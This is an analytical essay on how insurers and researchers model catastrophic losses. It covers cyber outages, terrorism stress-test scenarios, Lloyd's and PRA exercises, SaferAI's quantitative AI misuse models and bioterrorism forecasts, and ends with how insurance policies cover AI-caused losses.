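The share that insurers pay is just as uncertain, because business interruption cover usually starts after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Suppose a company loses $1 million an hour for 10 hours, and its insurer pays only for the hours after the waiting period. The claim is $6 million with a four-hour wait, $2 million with an eight-hour wait, and nothing with a 12-hour wait. A small error in the outage's length or the policy's terms can therefore change the estimated insured loss more than a large error in the number of computers that crashed.

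CyberCube said the CrowdStrike outage could be the largest insured loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, but was far smaller than the extreme scenarios in its models. The outage therefore does not test those scenarios. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effects had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*). Their account supports the consensus that the loss would be manageable, but it is too vague to show which estimate was closest.

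### Where cyber models disagree most

Some cyber insurance losses are too small or too scattered for a catastrophe model to represent well. The ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021 were mostly separate break-ins, so an insurer could have a very bad year without any single catastrophe. Guy Carpenter calls medium-sized events "Kitty Cats" and counted five between May 2023 and July 2024, including CrowdStrike and the attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments processor. It gives no separate loss for Change Healthcare, but warns that several such events in one contract year could cost the industry more than 10% of its premiums. On premiums of $15.8 billion, 10% is about $1.6 billion, as much as the loss from the single large event that insurers usually plan for.

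NotPetya's insured total was still rising after two years, so events from 2025 and 2026 probably can't yet show much about how accurate the models are. Modelers still concentrate on large single events. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) models ransomware attacks on an e-mail provider and on an operating system, as well as the mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

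Guy Carpenter also reports that the cyber models differ more at short return periods than at long ones. If more data brought agreement, one would expect the opposite, because medium-sized losses are much more common than extreme ones. The models may agree more on extreme losses because modelers use similar worst-case scenarios. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. RAND's three terrorism outlooks had a similar problem, since they all relied on one model and shared any mistakes in it.

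Disagreements about medium-sized losses are also the easiest to resolve. Suppose one model predicts a $500 million industry loss every two years on average, and another predicts one every 10 years. Five years without such a loss has a 3% chance under the first model and a 59% chance under the second. Insurers could run both models on the same policies and have useful evidence about which is more accurate within a few years, provided they recorded which claims came from which event. Guy Carpenter says the industry still needs to improve those records.

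## Stress-test scenarios without probabilities

An insurer that distrusts every estimate of how often terrorists will attack can still work out what a particular attack would cost. It can use a deterministic scenario, which is a specified event whose loss an analyst calculates without stating how likely the event is. In 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, set such a scenario for terrorism. Insurers had to assume that two-ton bombs exploded at the same time near the Lloyd's building in London, near the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and in another large financial center. According to Insurance Journal (2015), this was one of 11 scenarios, and insurers had to report their losses before and after reinsurance.

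The PRA's bombing scenario resembled what the British government calls a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of an event that planners still consider plausible enough to prepare for. The Bank of England uses a similar phrase, "severe but plausible", for its insurance scenarios. Worse attacks are possible, since terrorists could use larger bombs or a nuclear weapon. The scenario was also not a forecast, because the PRA did not say how likely the bombings were.

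A scenario also differs from a point on an exceedance probability curve because it gives the loss from one cause, while the curve gives the yearly chance of losing at least a given amount from any cause. Suppose the London bomb would cost an insurer £390 million and has a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, and that storms, floods and other attacks that would cost at least as much have a combined yearly chance of 1 in 125. The yearly chance of losing £390 million or more is then about 0.0002 + 0.008 = 0.0082, a return period of about 122 years.

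### The cost of one bomb

To calculate the £390 million, an analyst can draw damage rings around the bomb's position, as the Sunstone terrorism model does. The analyst then looks up what the insurer covers in each ring and applies each policy's terms. In this invented example, every policy has a £1 million deductible, and the policy on the tower pays at most £200 million.

| Distance from the bomb | Insured buildings | Damage to each | Insurer owes for each | Total owed |
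|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 m | 1 tower worth £300 million | 100%, or £300 million | £200 million | £200 million |
| 100–250 m | 10 offices worth £50 million each | 40%, or £20 million | £19 million | £190 million |
| 250–500 m | 100 shops worth £10 million each | 5%, or £0.5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The damage comes to £550 million, of which the insurer owes £390 million. The analyst has to apply the terms to each building separately, because the shops have £50 million of damage in total but none has a loss above its deductible. If reinsurers pay the part of the insurer's loss between £100 million and £350 million, they owe £250 million, and the insurer is left with £140 million.

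This calculation doesn't use a probability of attack, but the damage percentages are still estimates. The result also depends on the bomb's exact location. If the bomb went off slightly farther from the tower, so that the tower was in the middle ring and no other building changed rings, the insurer would owe £309 million before reinsurance.

### How Lloyd's and the PRA use scenarios

Lloyd's is a market made up of syndicates, each a group of investors backing an insurance business. Every syndicate must report its estimated losses from a set of compulsory events. For 2026, Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* lists windstorms on several coasts, earthquakes in the United States and Japan, a British flood, terrorism and cyber risks. Syndicates also report on events that they define themselves. Lloyd's adds up the losses from each compulsory event across the market, because losses that don't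 alarm any single syndicate may be large in total.

Lloyd's 2026 guidelines limit a syndicate's loss before reinsurance from any compulsory event to 80% of its required capital plus forecast profit. The limit for the loss after reinsurance is 30%. If the insurer in the example were a syndicate whose capital and profit totalled £500 million, its limits would be £400 million and £150 million. Its losses of £390 million and £140 million would be just within those limits. Insuring one more £50 million office in the middle ring would raise the losses to £409 million and £159 million, over both limits.

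Other organizations collect similar figures. Moody's, which owns the modeling company RMS, sells a terrorism scenario model and advertises that its results can be used for Lloyd's scenarios, the questionnaire of the rating agency AM Best and the US Treasury's collection of terrorism insurance data. A rating agency can use the modeled losses to check whether one attack would consume too much of an insurer's capital.

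The PRA's most recent test of general insurers (those outside life insurance) ran for three weeks in May 2026. The events, which the PRA released one after another, included a fall in financial markets, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a British windstorm. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports the results, which the PRA published on November 23. The 25 participants, which included the Lloyd's market, represent more than 80% of the sector. None fell below its required capital. The fall in markets reduced the participants' combined capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%.

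Reinsurance reduced the losses from the insured events by about 72%, so the result depends heavily on reinsurers paying. If they paid only three-quarters of what they owed, the insurers' own share of the loss would rise from 28% to 46%, an increase of almost two-thirds. The PRA found that no reinsurer was responsible for more than 10% of the losses from any one event, which limits the damage if a single reinsurer fails. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with other businesses in the same corporate group, and the exercise did not test whether those groups could support all their businesses at once.

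Losses in the ransomware scenario were fairly modest before reinsurance, but after reinsurance they were within the range of the natural catastrophe losses. This suggests reinsurance covered a smaller share of the ransomware losses than of the natural catastrophe losses. Insurers also estimated cyber losses in considerably different ways, and they relied heavily on judgment because historical data and models are less developed for widespread cyber incidents than for many natural catastrophes. Several insurers had trouble getting enough detail about the technology and suppliers their customers depend on.

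The LMA, the trade association for Lloyd's underwriters, says the PRA presented the exercise as a "fire drill" rather than a check of insurers' models. The result is therefore better evidence of how insurers would manage a crisis than of how accurate their loss estimates are. Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, report that the industry complained about the heavy reporting demands. The PRA doesn't plan another test like this before 2029.

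### The case for leaving out the odds

The best reason to use scenarios for terrorism is that the attack rate is usually the least reliable number in the model. An insurer that finds it has £300 million of exposure in one tower can reduce its share of the building's policy without judging how likely terrorists are to attack it. Before September 11, insurers could have used a simple calculation like the one above to see how much they stood to lose in central Manhattan, even if they thought an attack there very unlikely.

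Other people can also check a scenario. If two insurers model the same bomb attack on the same buildings and one reports twice the loss of the other, they can compare damage percentages and policy terms until they find the reason. They can't settle a disagreement about a 1-in-250-year loss this way, and even 20 years without such a loss would be little evidence for either estimate. The PRA gave insurers the same hypothetical cyber attack and found that their loss estimates differed widely.

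### What the choice of scenario leaves out

Choosing the event still requires a judgment about likelihood. The PRA asked about two-ton bombs, although the 5-kiloton nuclear explosion that RMS modeled in Chicago would have cost far more. The PRA presumably thought the nuclear attack was too unlikely, or too large for any insurer to prepare for. "Severe but plausible" implies a probability without stating it, so two people can agree on the phrase while one means 1 in 50 and the other means 1 in 5,000.

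Leaving out probabilities causes a problem when one limit applies to many events. Suppose one syndicate would lose 30% of its capital and profit in a Florida windstorm with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and another would lose 30% in a bombing with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. Both are at the Lloyd's limit, but the first is 50 times as likely to suffer its loss.

Insurers can also prepare for the listed scenarios and be ruined by something else. Before COVID-19, many ran pandemic scenarios every year, but few imagined that nearly all events would be canceled at once. Lloyd's compulsory list for 2026 does not include a pandemic. The list changes, though, and the LMA (2026) reported in January that Lloyd's was developing scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit crisis. The PRA also expects insurers to run reverse stress tests, which start from the insurer's failure and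 work back to the events that could cause it. This is a good way to find a missing scenario, but somebody still has to be able to imagine the event.

Attackers may avoid the targets listed in a scenario. This matters a great deal if a government protects only those targets, as in Brown and Cox's example of an attacker who reads the defender's ranking. It matters less for an insurer's capital, since few terrorists choose a building by who insures it. Insurers are more likely than attackers to exploit a published scenario. The insurer in the example could cover an office 260 meters from the bomb instead of one 240 meters away and report a smaller loss, with almost no change in its real risk. The PRA made this harder by releasing events during the exercise.

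The most serious limitation is that a scenario alone can't show whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose an insurer can spend £2 million a year on reinsurance that pays £100 million after this bombing and nothing otherwise. On average, the cover pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the bombing is above 2%. If the insurer's experts all put the chance below 0.1%, it can tell that the cover is expensive even if they disagree on the exact number. It might still buy the cover if the loss would otherwise bankrupt it.

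### Adding a rough probability

Britain's National Risk Register is the government's public list of major risks. Its 2023 edition describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, scores its impact and puts its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The likelihoods cover two years for malicious attacks and five years for other risks.

Bands this wide don't require much precision from experts, but they also limit what a planner can conclude. Suppose an attack and a flood would each cost £1 billion, and both are in the 1–5% band. Because the band covers a different period for each, the attack's chance is roughly 0.5–2.5% a year and the flood's is 0.2–1%. Their expected costs are therefore £5–25 million and £2–10 million a year. Guarding against the attack probably deserves more money, but the ranges overlap. A planner who overlooked the different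 periods would think the two risks were equal.

The PRA's 2026 test also combined scenarios with probabilities, though less obviously. Insurers calculated their losses from events that had no assigned probabilities, and the PRA compared the results with a capital requirement designed to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. For terrorism, many insurers similarly use scenarios to limit how much they cover in one place and a probabilistic model to help set prices. This is sensible because an error in the estimated attack rate then affects their profits more than their survival.

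### The call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) accused British regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to the risks of AI. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) quotes the committee's recommendation that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority "must conduct AI-specific stress testing", which neither was doing at the time.

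Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the "wait and see" label in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), but agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable for understanding AI. The Bank was analyzing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, and planned to use the results in its wider stress tests. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and to simulate whether AI trading agents might all sell at once. A taskforce that the Bank supports had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies.

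Breeden answered the charge of inactivity well in her letter, but she did not promise the separate test that the committee wanted. The Bank's internal analysis of the economy also can't show an insurer which of its policies would pay after an AI-assisted attack. In October, Rees (2026) reported in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* that AI was one option for the Bank's next test of the whole financial system, and that the Bank had not made a decision. The test then under way already included a fall in the value of AI companies. The committee's case grew stronger in November, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that more capable AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

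"AI stress test" can refer to several different scenarios. A fall in AI share prices would reduce the value of insurers' investments, while a cyberattack carried out with AI would lead to claims. The PRA's 2026 results suggest that the fall in share prices could matter more to insurers' capital, even though it could happen without an AI system malfunctioning or helping a criminal.

Insurers have few standard scenarios for harm that AI itself causes. Lloyd's compulsory list has a heading for cyber risks but none for AI. Lloyd's also publishes systemic risk scenarios with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, but according to its *Research methodology*, these are meant to encourage creative thinking about plausible futures and do not replace or inform the compulsory ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls on risk modelers to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios and suggests that the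 PRA, the Council of Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office commission them. It warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. That risk is a reason to develop such scenarios, but an insurer can't calculate its own claims from these totals.

### What an AI scenario needs to specify

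A usable scenario gives enough detail for different insurers to calculate comparable losses. Suppose 2,000 of an insurer's customers use the same accounting program. The program's maker publishes a security fix, and criminals use an open-weight model to turn the fix into a working attack. When the attack begins, 800 of the customers (40%) have not installed the fix. The criminals break into half of these 800 within three days, before the maker shuts the service down. Each of the 400 victims loses £2 million and has a deductible of £500,000, so the insurer owes 400 × £1.5 million, or £600 million.

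The insurer can now change one detail at a time. If only 20% of customers had failed to install the fix, the loss would be £300 million. If the criminals could have broken into only 100 companies without AI, the loss would have been £150 million, so AI accounts for £450 million of the original total. Without that comparison, the insurer might blame AI for losses that the criminals would have caused without it.

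The author also needs to say which policies apply, since NotPetya's largest insured losses came from property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The scenario should have a date and specify what the AI model can do, because a better model or a faster way of distributing fixes could make the figures obsolete within months. These details let someone else find the mistake if the £600 million is wrong, though they don't make the attack more likely to happen as described.

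### Capability thresholds

AI developers' safety policies also avoid probabilities, but they do so by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to taking extra precautions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model.

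OpenAI's policy addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses that scale to help decide which abilities to track, without having to estimate how many people will attempt an attack or how many will die. A developer also doesn't need to be sure that a model has crossed a threshold before adding protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

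This is useful when a developer has to decide quickly, because it can test a model's abilities before release but can't observe the intentions of future users. However, very different risks can trigger the same response. A model available to 1,000 vetted researchers and one available to 100 million people could both cross the threshold, although far more people could try to misuse the second.

Choosing a threshold also involves an implicit judgment about likelihood, as choosing a two-ton bomb for a stress test does. A developer that acts when a model can help novices, but not when it can help only experts, has presumably judged that an attack is more likely in the first case because there are more novices. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer could simulate a few specified attacks with and without each safeguard to estimate how much harm it prevents. It would still need at least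 a rough probability of attack to decide how much the safeguards are worth.

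## Quantitative AI misuse models built with these methods

To know how much harm its safeguards prevent, a developer has to estimate how many attacks people will attempt and how much damage those attacks will do. The research organization SaferAI has made one of the most detailed public efforts to do this. In December 2025 it published a general method and used it to build nine models of cyberattacks.

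### Four numbers multiplied together

SaferAI's basic calculation is

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst calculates this for attackers without AI and again for attackers with it, and the difference is the uplift. The following example for ransomware groups uses invented figures.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
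| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage a year | $100 million | $247.5 million | 2.5 |

The expected damage more than doubles because the increases multiply, even though no single number rises by more than half. A test of the AI model's hacking skill would mainly help estimate the third row.

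SaferAI calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps. If an attack has three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, it succeeds 10% of the time. If AI raises the first two chances to 60% and 50%, it succeeds 15% of the time. This method doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before.

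*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides the work into six steps, most of which come from older fields.

| Step | What the analyst does | Main source of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses representative combinations of attacker, target and type of attack | Scenario analysis |
| 2 | Breaks each attack into stages | Event trees and fault trees |
| 3 | Estimates every number without AI | Incident records and expert review |
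| 4 | Chooses a measure of AI ability for each number | AI benchmarks |
| 5 | Estimates every number again at several levels of AI ability | Structured expert judgment |
| 6 | Combines the estimates into a range of results | Monte Carlo simulation |

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes, the reverse of an event tree. Monte Carlo simulation, which DHS used in its bioterrorism assessment, repeatedly draws random values.

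The fifth step links benchmarks to harm. Experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate the chance that a given group with access to it would complete a given stage of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. They then discuss and revise their answers, much as AIR's terrorism panels did.

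For each draw, the computer takes all the numbers from one expert. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 30 attempts with a 30% chance. Their forecasts are one and nine successes a year, which average five. Averaging the inputs first would give 20 attempts at 20%, or four successes. Washburn's advice to drop the ranges from the bioterrorism model doesn't apply here, because an expert who gives a high value for one number may also give high values for others.

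### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to attackers ranging from amateurs to the best state hackers. It measured AI ability with Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The best AI systems in October 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

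| Attacker | Attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect payments | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| | Theft and sale of logins | Higher |
| About 10 professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a site with traffic | Higher |
| | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
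| | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Higher |
| | Sabotage of a major power utility | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

The estimates and their uncertainty generally rose again for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Of the four main numbers, the one that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker.

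Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later SaferAI post, work on the scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The mean damage with AI was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, so a minority of very high estimates accounted for much of the average. Some experts also seemed to misjudge their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

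### AI models in place of experts

For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also had it estimate the small-company scenario to compare its answers with those of the human experts.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the human figure, the expected damage would be one-eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the total uplift was sometimes more than 10 times the simulated experts' estimate.

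The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same AI model. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, although the instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

These weaknesses affect the two surprising results in the table. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI had. For quantities, the study fits a curve whose mean is

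(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 120, so its mean is 35. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 22 but narrows the range to 15 to 35. The mean falls to 23, even though the expert thinks AI helps. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers, and the same problem may have lowered the other results.

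To check its work, SaferAI secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model without AI and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but the test didn't cover the estimates of uplift. The simulated experts also gave similar answers, within 3.6 percentage points, whether SaferAI described an AI system by its Cybench or its BountyBench score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions.

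### An average with a range around it

SaferAI wants its method to support claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in annual damage". The simulation shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, but not how much the damage would vary from year to year. Its results are therefore not points on an exceedance probability curve, even though the quoted claim sounds like one.

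Suppose every expert agrees that an attack has a 1% chance each year of costing $10 billion and otherwise costs nothing. The average annual loss is then $100 million, with no uncertainty about that average. SaferAI's simulation would show no chance of damage above $1 billion, while an insurer's curve would correctly show a 1% chance.

The difference matters a great deal for an attack on a power grid but less for phishing, where many small losses add up to a fairly steady total. SaferAI says its approach probably underestimates the total when a few extreme losses dominate, and recommends modeling those losses separately.

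### Attackers and defenders who respond

The nine scenarios have fixed attackers and targets. If small companies improved their security, an analyst could lower the chance of success in the scenario where ransomware groups attack them, but the model would not account for the groups switching to larger companies or other kinds of crime. SaferAI used event trees but not adversarial risk analysis, which would derive the attackers' choices from their goals.

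The models also assume that defenses stay the same as AI improves. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for a small water company, but less plausible for large software makers, some of which had Mythos Preview months before attackers had anything similar.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* noted that if attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defense. In the ransomware example, if higher profits attract 200 groups instead of 120, the expected damage rises from $247.5 million to $412.5 million. If companies then improve their security enough to cut the chance of success from 15% to 8%, the expected damage falls to $220 million. SaferAI's calculation includes neither response unless an expert happens to allow for it.

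SaferAI agreed that its fixed assumptions were probably the biggest drawback. It could add links between the numbers, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might make the result worse.

The commenter suggested asking experts directly for the total damage, so they could account for whatever they thought important. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show defenders which stage of an attack to concentrate on. It also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. The commenter answered that experts who agree on every part but not on the total must disagree with how the model combines the parts. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and compare the results. A large difference would suggest that the model had left out something the experts considered important.

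The models also assume that attackers get full use of the AI system, whatever its safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets access. This would assume that everyone blocked by a safeguard gives up, so an analyst would still need to account for the harm done by those who switch to another system.

### Bands instead of precise numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and three co-authors (2025), asks for less precision. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes it, the analyst places the likelihood and the severity of each scenario in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, then reads the risk from a table with 10 levels. The likelihood comes from a short formula:

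P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, their product is 0.001. Each probability is estimated given that the previous condition holds, so the conditions don't need to be independent. When experts disagree by a factor of 10, bands show the uncertainty better than a figure like $247.5 million.

The probability bands can hide real improvements. If a safeguard cuts a yearly probability from 0.8% to 0.2%, the scenario stays in the same band, which runs from 0.1% to 1%. The formula's middle term also combines the number of attackers, their goals and their response to defenses, so an expert would have to judge them all at once. The formula gives a risk level for each scenario, which an insurer could not use as a loss distribution.

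### Estimates for biological attacks

The most developed public estimate of biological risk covers only epidemics that an individual or very small group causes with an engineered virus. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six numbers: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths if it does.

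Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps plan attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Yearly chance of such an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
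| Righetti, with the AI abilities | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with the AI abilities | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The estimates with AI assume no further safeguards. They also depend on a judgment about motives, because Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of graduates who try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. This doubling is perhaps the hardest number in the model to support with evidence. Without it, graduates would contribute half as much to the risk with AI.

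Righetti's figure of 14,000 expected deaths is a yearly average. Most years would have no deaths, and an epidemic might kill 2.5 million. The figure is the middle of Righetti's range for that average, but the range is lopsided, so its mean can be far higher. On a log-normal curve with a similar spread, the mean would be about four times the middle value. An official who compares the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it would prevent on average should use the mean, so 14,000 may be too low for that purpose even if Righetti's inputs are right.

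The model separates people by training, which captures some of the connection between skill and willingness to attack. It does not include an estimate for people who fail to make a virus and turn to another weapon. Righetti leaves anthrax and state programs to separate analyses.

A larger survey found a similar increase. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified levels of ability. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute also helped with a survey for Righetti, and Righetti's reviewers had seen the original estimates, so the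 agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies.

The record of such epidemics can't soon show whether AI has raised the rate, because 25 years without one would be likely either way, with a 96% chance at Righetti's baseline rate and a 78% chance at the rate with AI. Experiments can test some of the inputs, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports experts' concern that laboratory work relies on unwritten skills, which makes both the baseline and the uplift hard to measure.

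### A forecast for computer worms

GovAI, the research organization where Righetti works, has also modeled worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage worms cause. It identifies attackers' main obstacle as finding a flaw that lets a worm take control of widely used software without any user action.

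The report surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters about a world in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to overcome that obstacle. When they assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

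The first result is the chance that losses exceed a stated amount, which is closer to what an insurer uses than SaferAI's average. The threshold is also realistic, because NotPetya caused about $10 billion in economic losses. The forecast covers a single year, but a year without such a worm would be little evidence for or against the forecast unless attackers had gained the ability.

### Comparisons with real attacks

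SaferAI has not yet compared its models with records of real incidents, though its method makes that possible. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage stays the same, something in the model is probably wrong.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that tests of AI's hacking ability omit whether criminals have a reason to use AI and how much harm it would add. They use phishing as an example. AI could already write convincing e-mails in 2023, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing that year. Another count of phishing fell suddenly when a provider of free web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the e-mails was probably not what limited the criminals, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

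Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading AI models of the time on 100 realistic requests for help with hacking. The models answered at least 90% of them, and the best was right 55% of the time. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the help neither cut attackers' costs much nor enabled complete beginners to carry out an attack. The argument remains relevant even though the scores are out of date. Its main weakness is that analysts may fail to foresee which abilities criminals will want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept this, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to choose.

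SaferAI's models partly meet Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection by including the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Swanda also co-wrote the cyber study. Yet the study's simulated experts found the largest uplift in phishing, partly because AI can write personalized e-mails. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), a blog post from a cyber insurer, gives that result some support. It reports that AI is making phishing and similar deception much more effective, while the most striking AI attacks of early 2026, including a ransomware operation that ran without a human operator, led to no claims from its customers. One insurer's customers are a small sample, but the lack of claims from those attacks fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point that a new ability may take time to cause losses.

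Better data now exist for comparing the models with real attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies a year of real attacks by the same standard list of attack stages that SaferAI uses. An analyst could check whether criminals use AI most at the stages where the models predict the most uplift. However, the records come from Anthropic, so they mainly cover misuse of its own systems that it detected.

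SaferAI has also made a prediction that others could check. One of its models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data, enough for security companies to notice. But defenses will have changed by then too, so a rise in attacks might have other causes, and AI might have a real effect even if attacks don't rise. SaferAI therefore favors controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, and would like to publish its predictions before the results are known. Trials avoid the problem of changing defenses, but they can test only the AI systems that exist at the time, and nobody can run one with a state's best hackers attacking a real weapons maker.

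## How insurers cover, exclude and price AI losses

Unlike SaferAI, which could call its figures illustrative, an insurer has to set a price and then pay the claims. The AI losses insurers deal with are usually more ordinary than an attack on a power grid. For example, IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that Air Canada had to honor a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger.

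Coverage for a larger mistake of the same kind would depend heavily on the policy. In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm uses an AI agent to answer clients' questions. The agent wrongly tells a manufacturer that it qualifies for a tax credit. The manufacturer relies on the answer, loses $400,000 and sues the firm.

| The firm's policy | Position on the $400,000 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Outside the policy | It pays for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, and this loss is purely financial |
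| Professional liability that doesn't mention AI | Silent, with a good case for payment | It pays for mistakes in the firm's services |
| Professional liability with a broad AI exclusion | Excluded | The claim arose from the use of AI |
| Cyber | Silent, with a weak case for payment | It mainly pays for security failures, and nobody broke in |
| AI liability that names false answers | Affirmative | The wording expressly covers this kind of mistake |

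Affirmative coverage expressly includes a kind of loss, and an exclusion expressly removes one. When a policy does neither, its coverage is silent, and the firm and its insurer may disagree about whether the policy applies. Here the professional liability insurer could argue that the policy covers advice from accountants, not from software.

Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that existing policies probably cover injuries and physical damage caused by AI, but cover discrimination and purely financial losses less reliably. Munich Re sells insurance to fill such gaps, so it has an interest in finding them. The table supports its view of general liability policies, but a firm with good professional liability cover may have less need for a separate AI policy.

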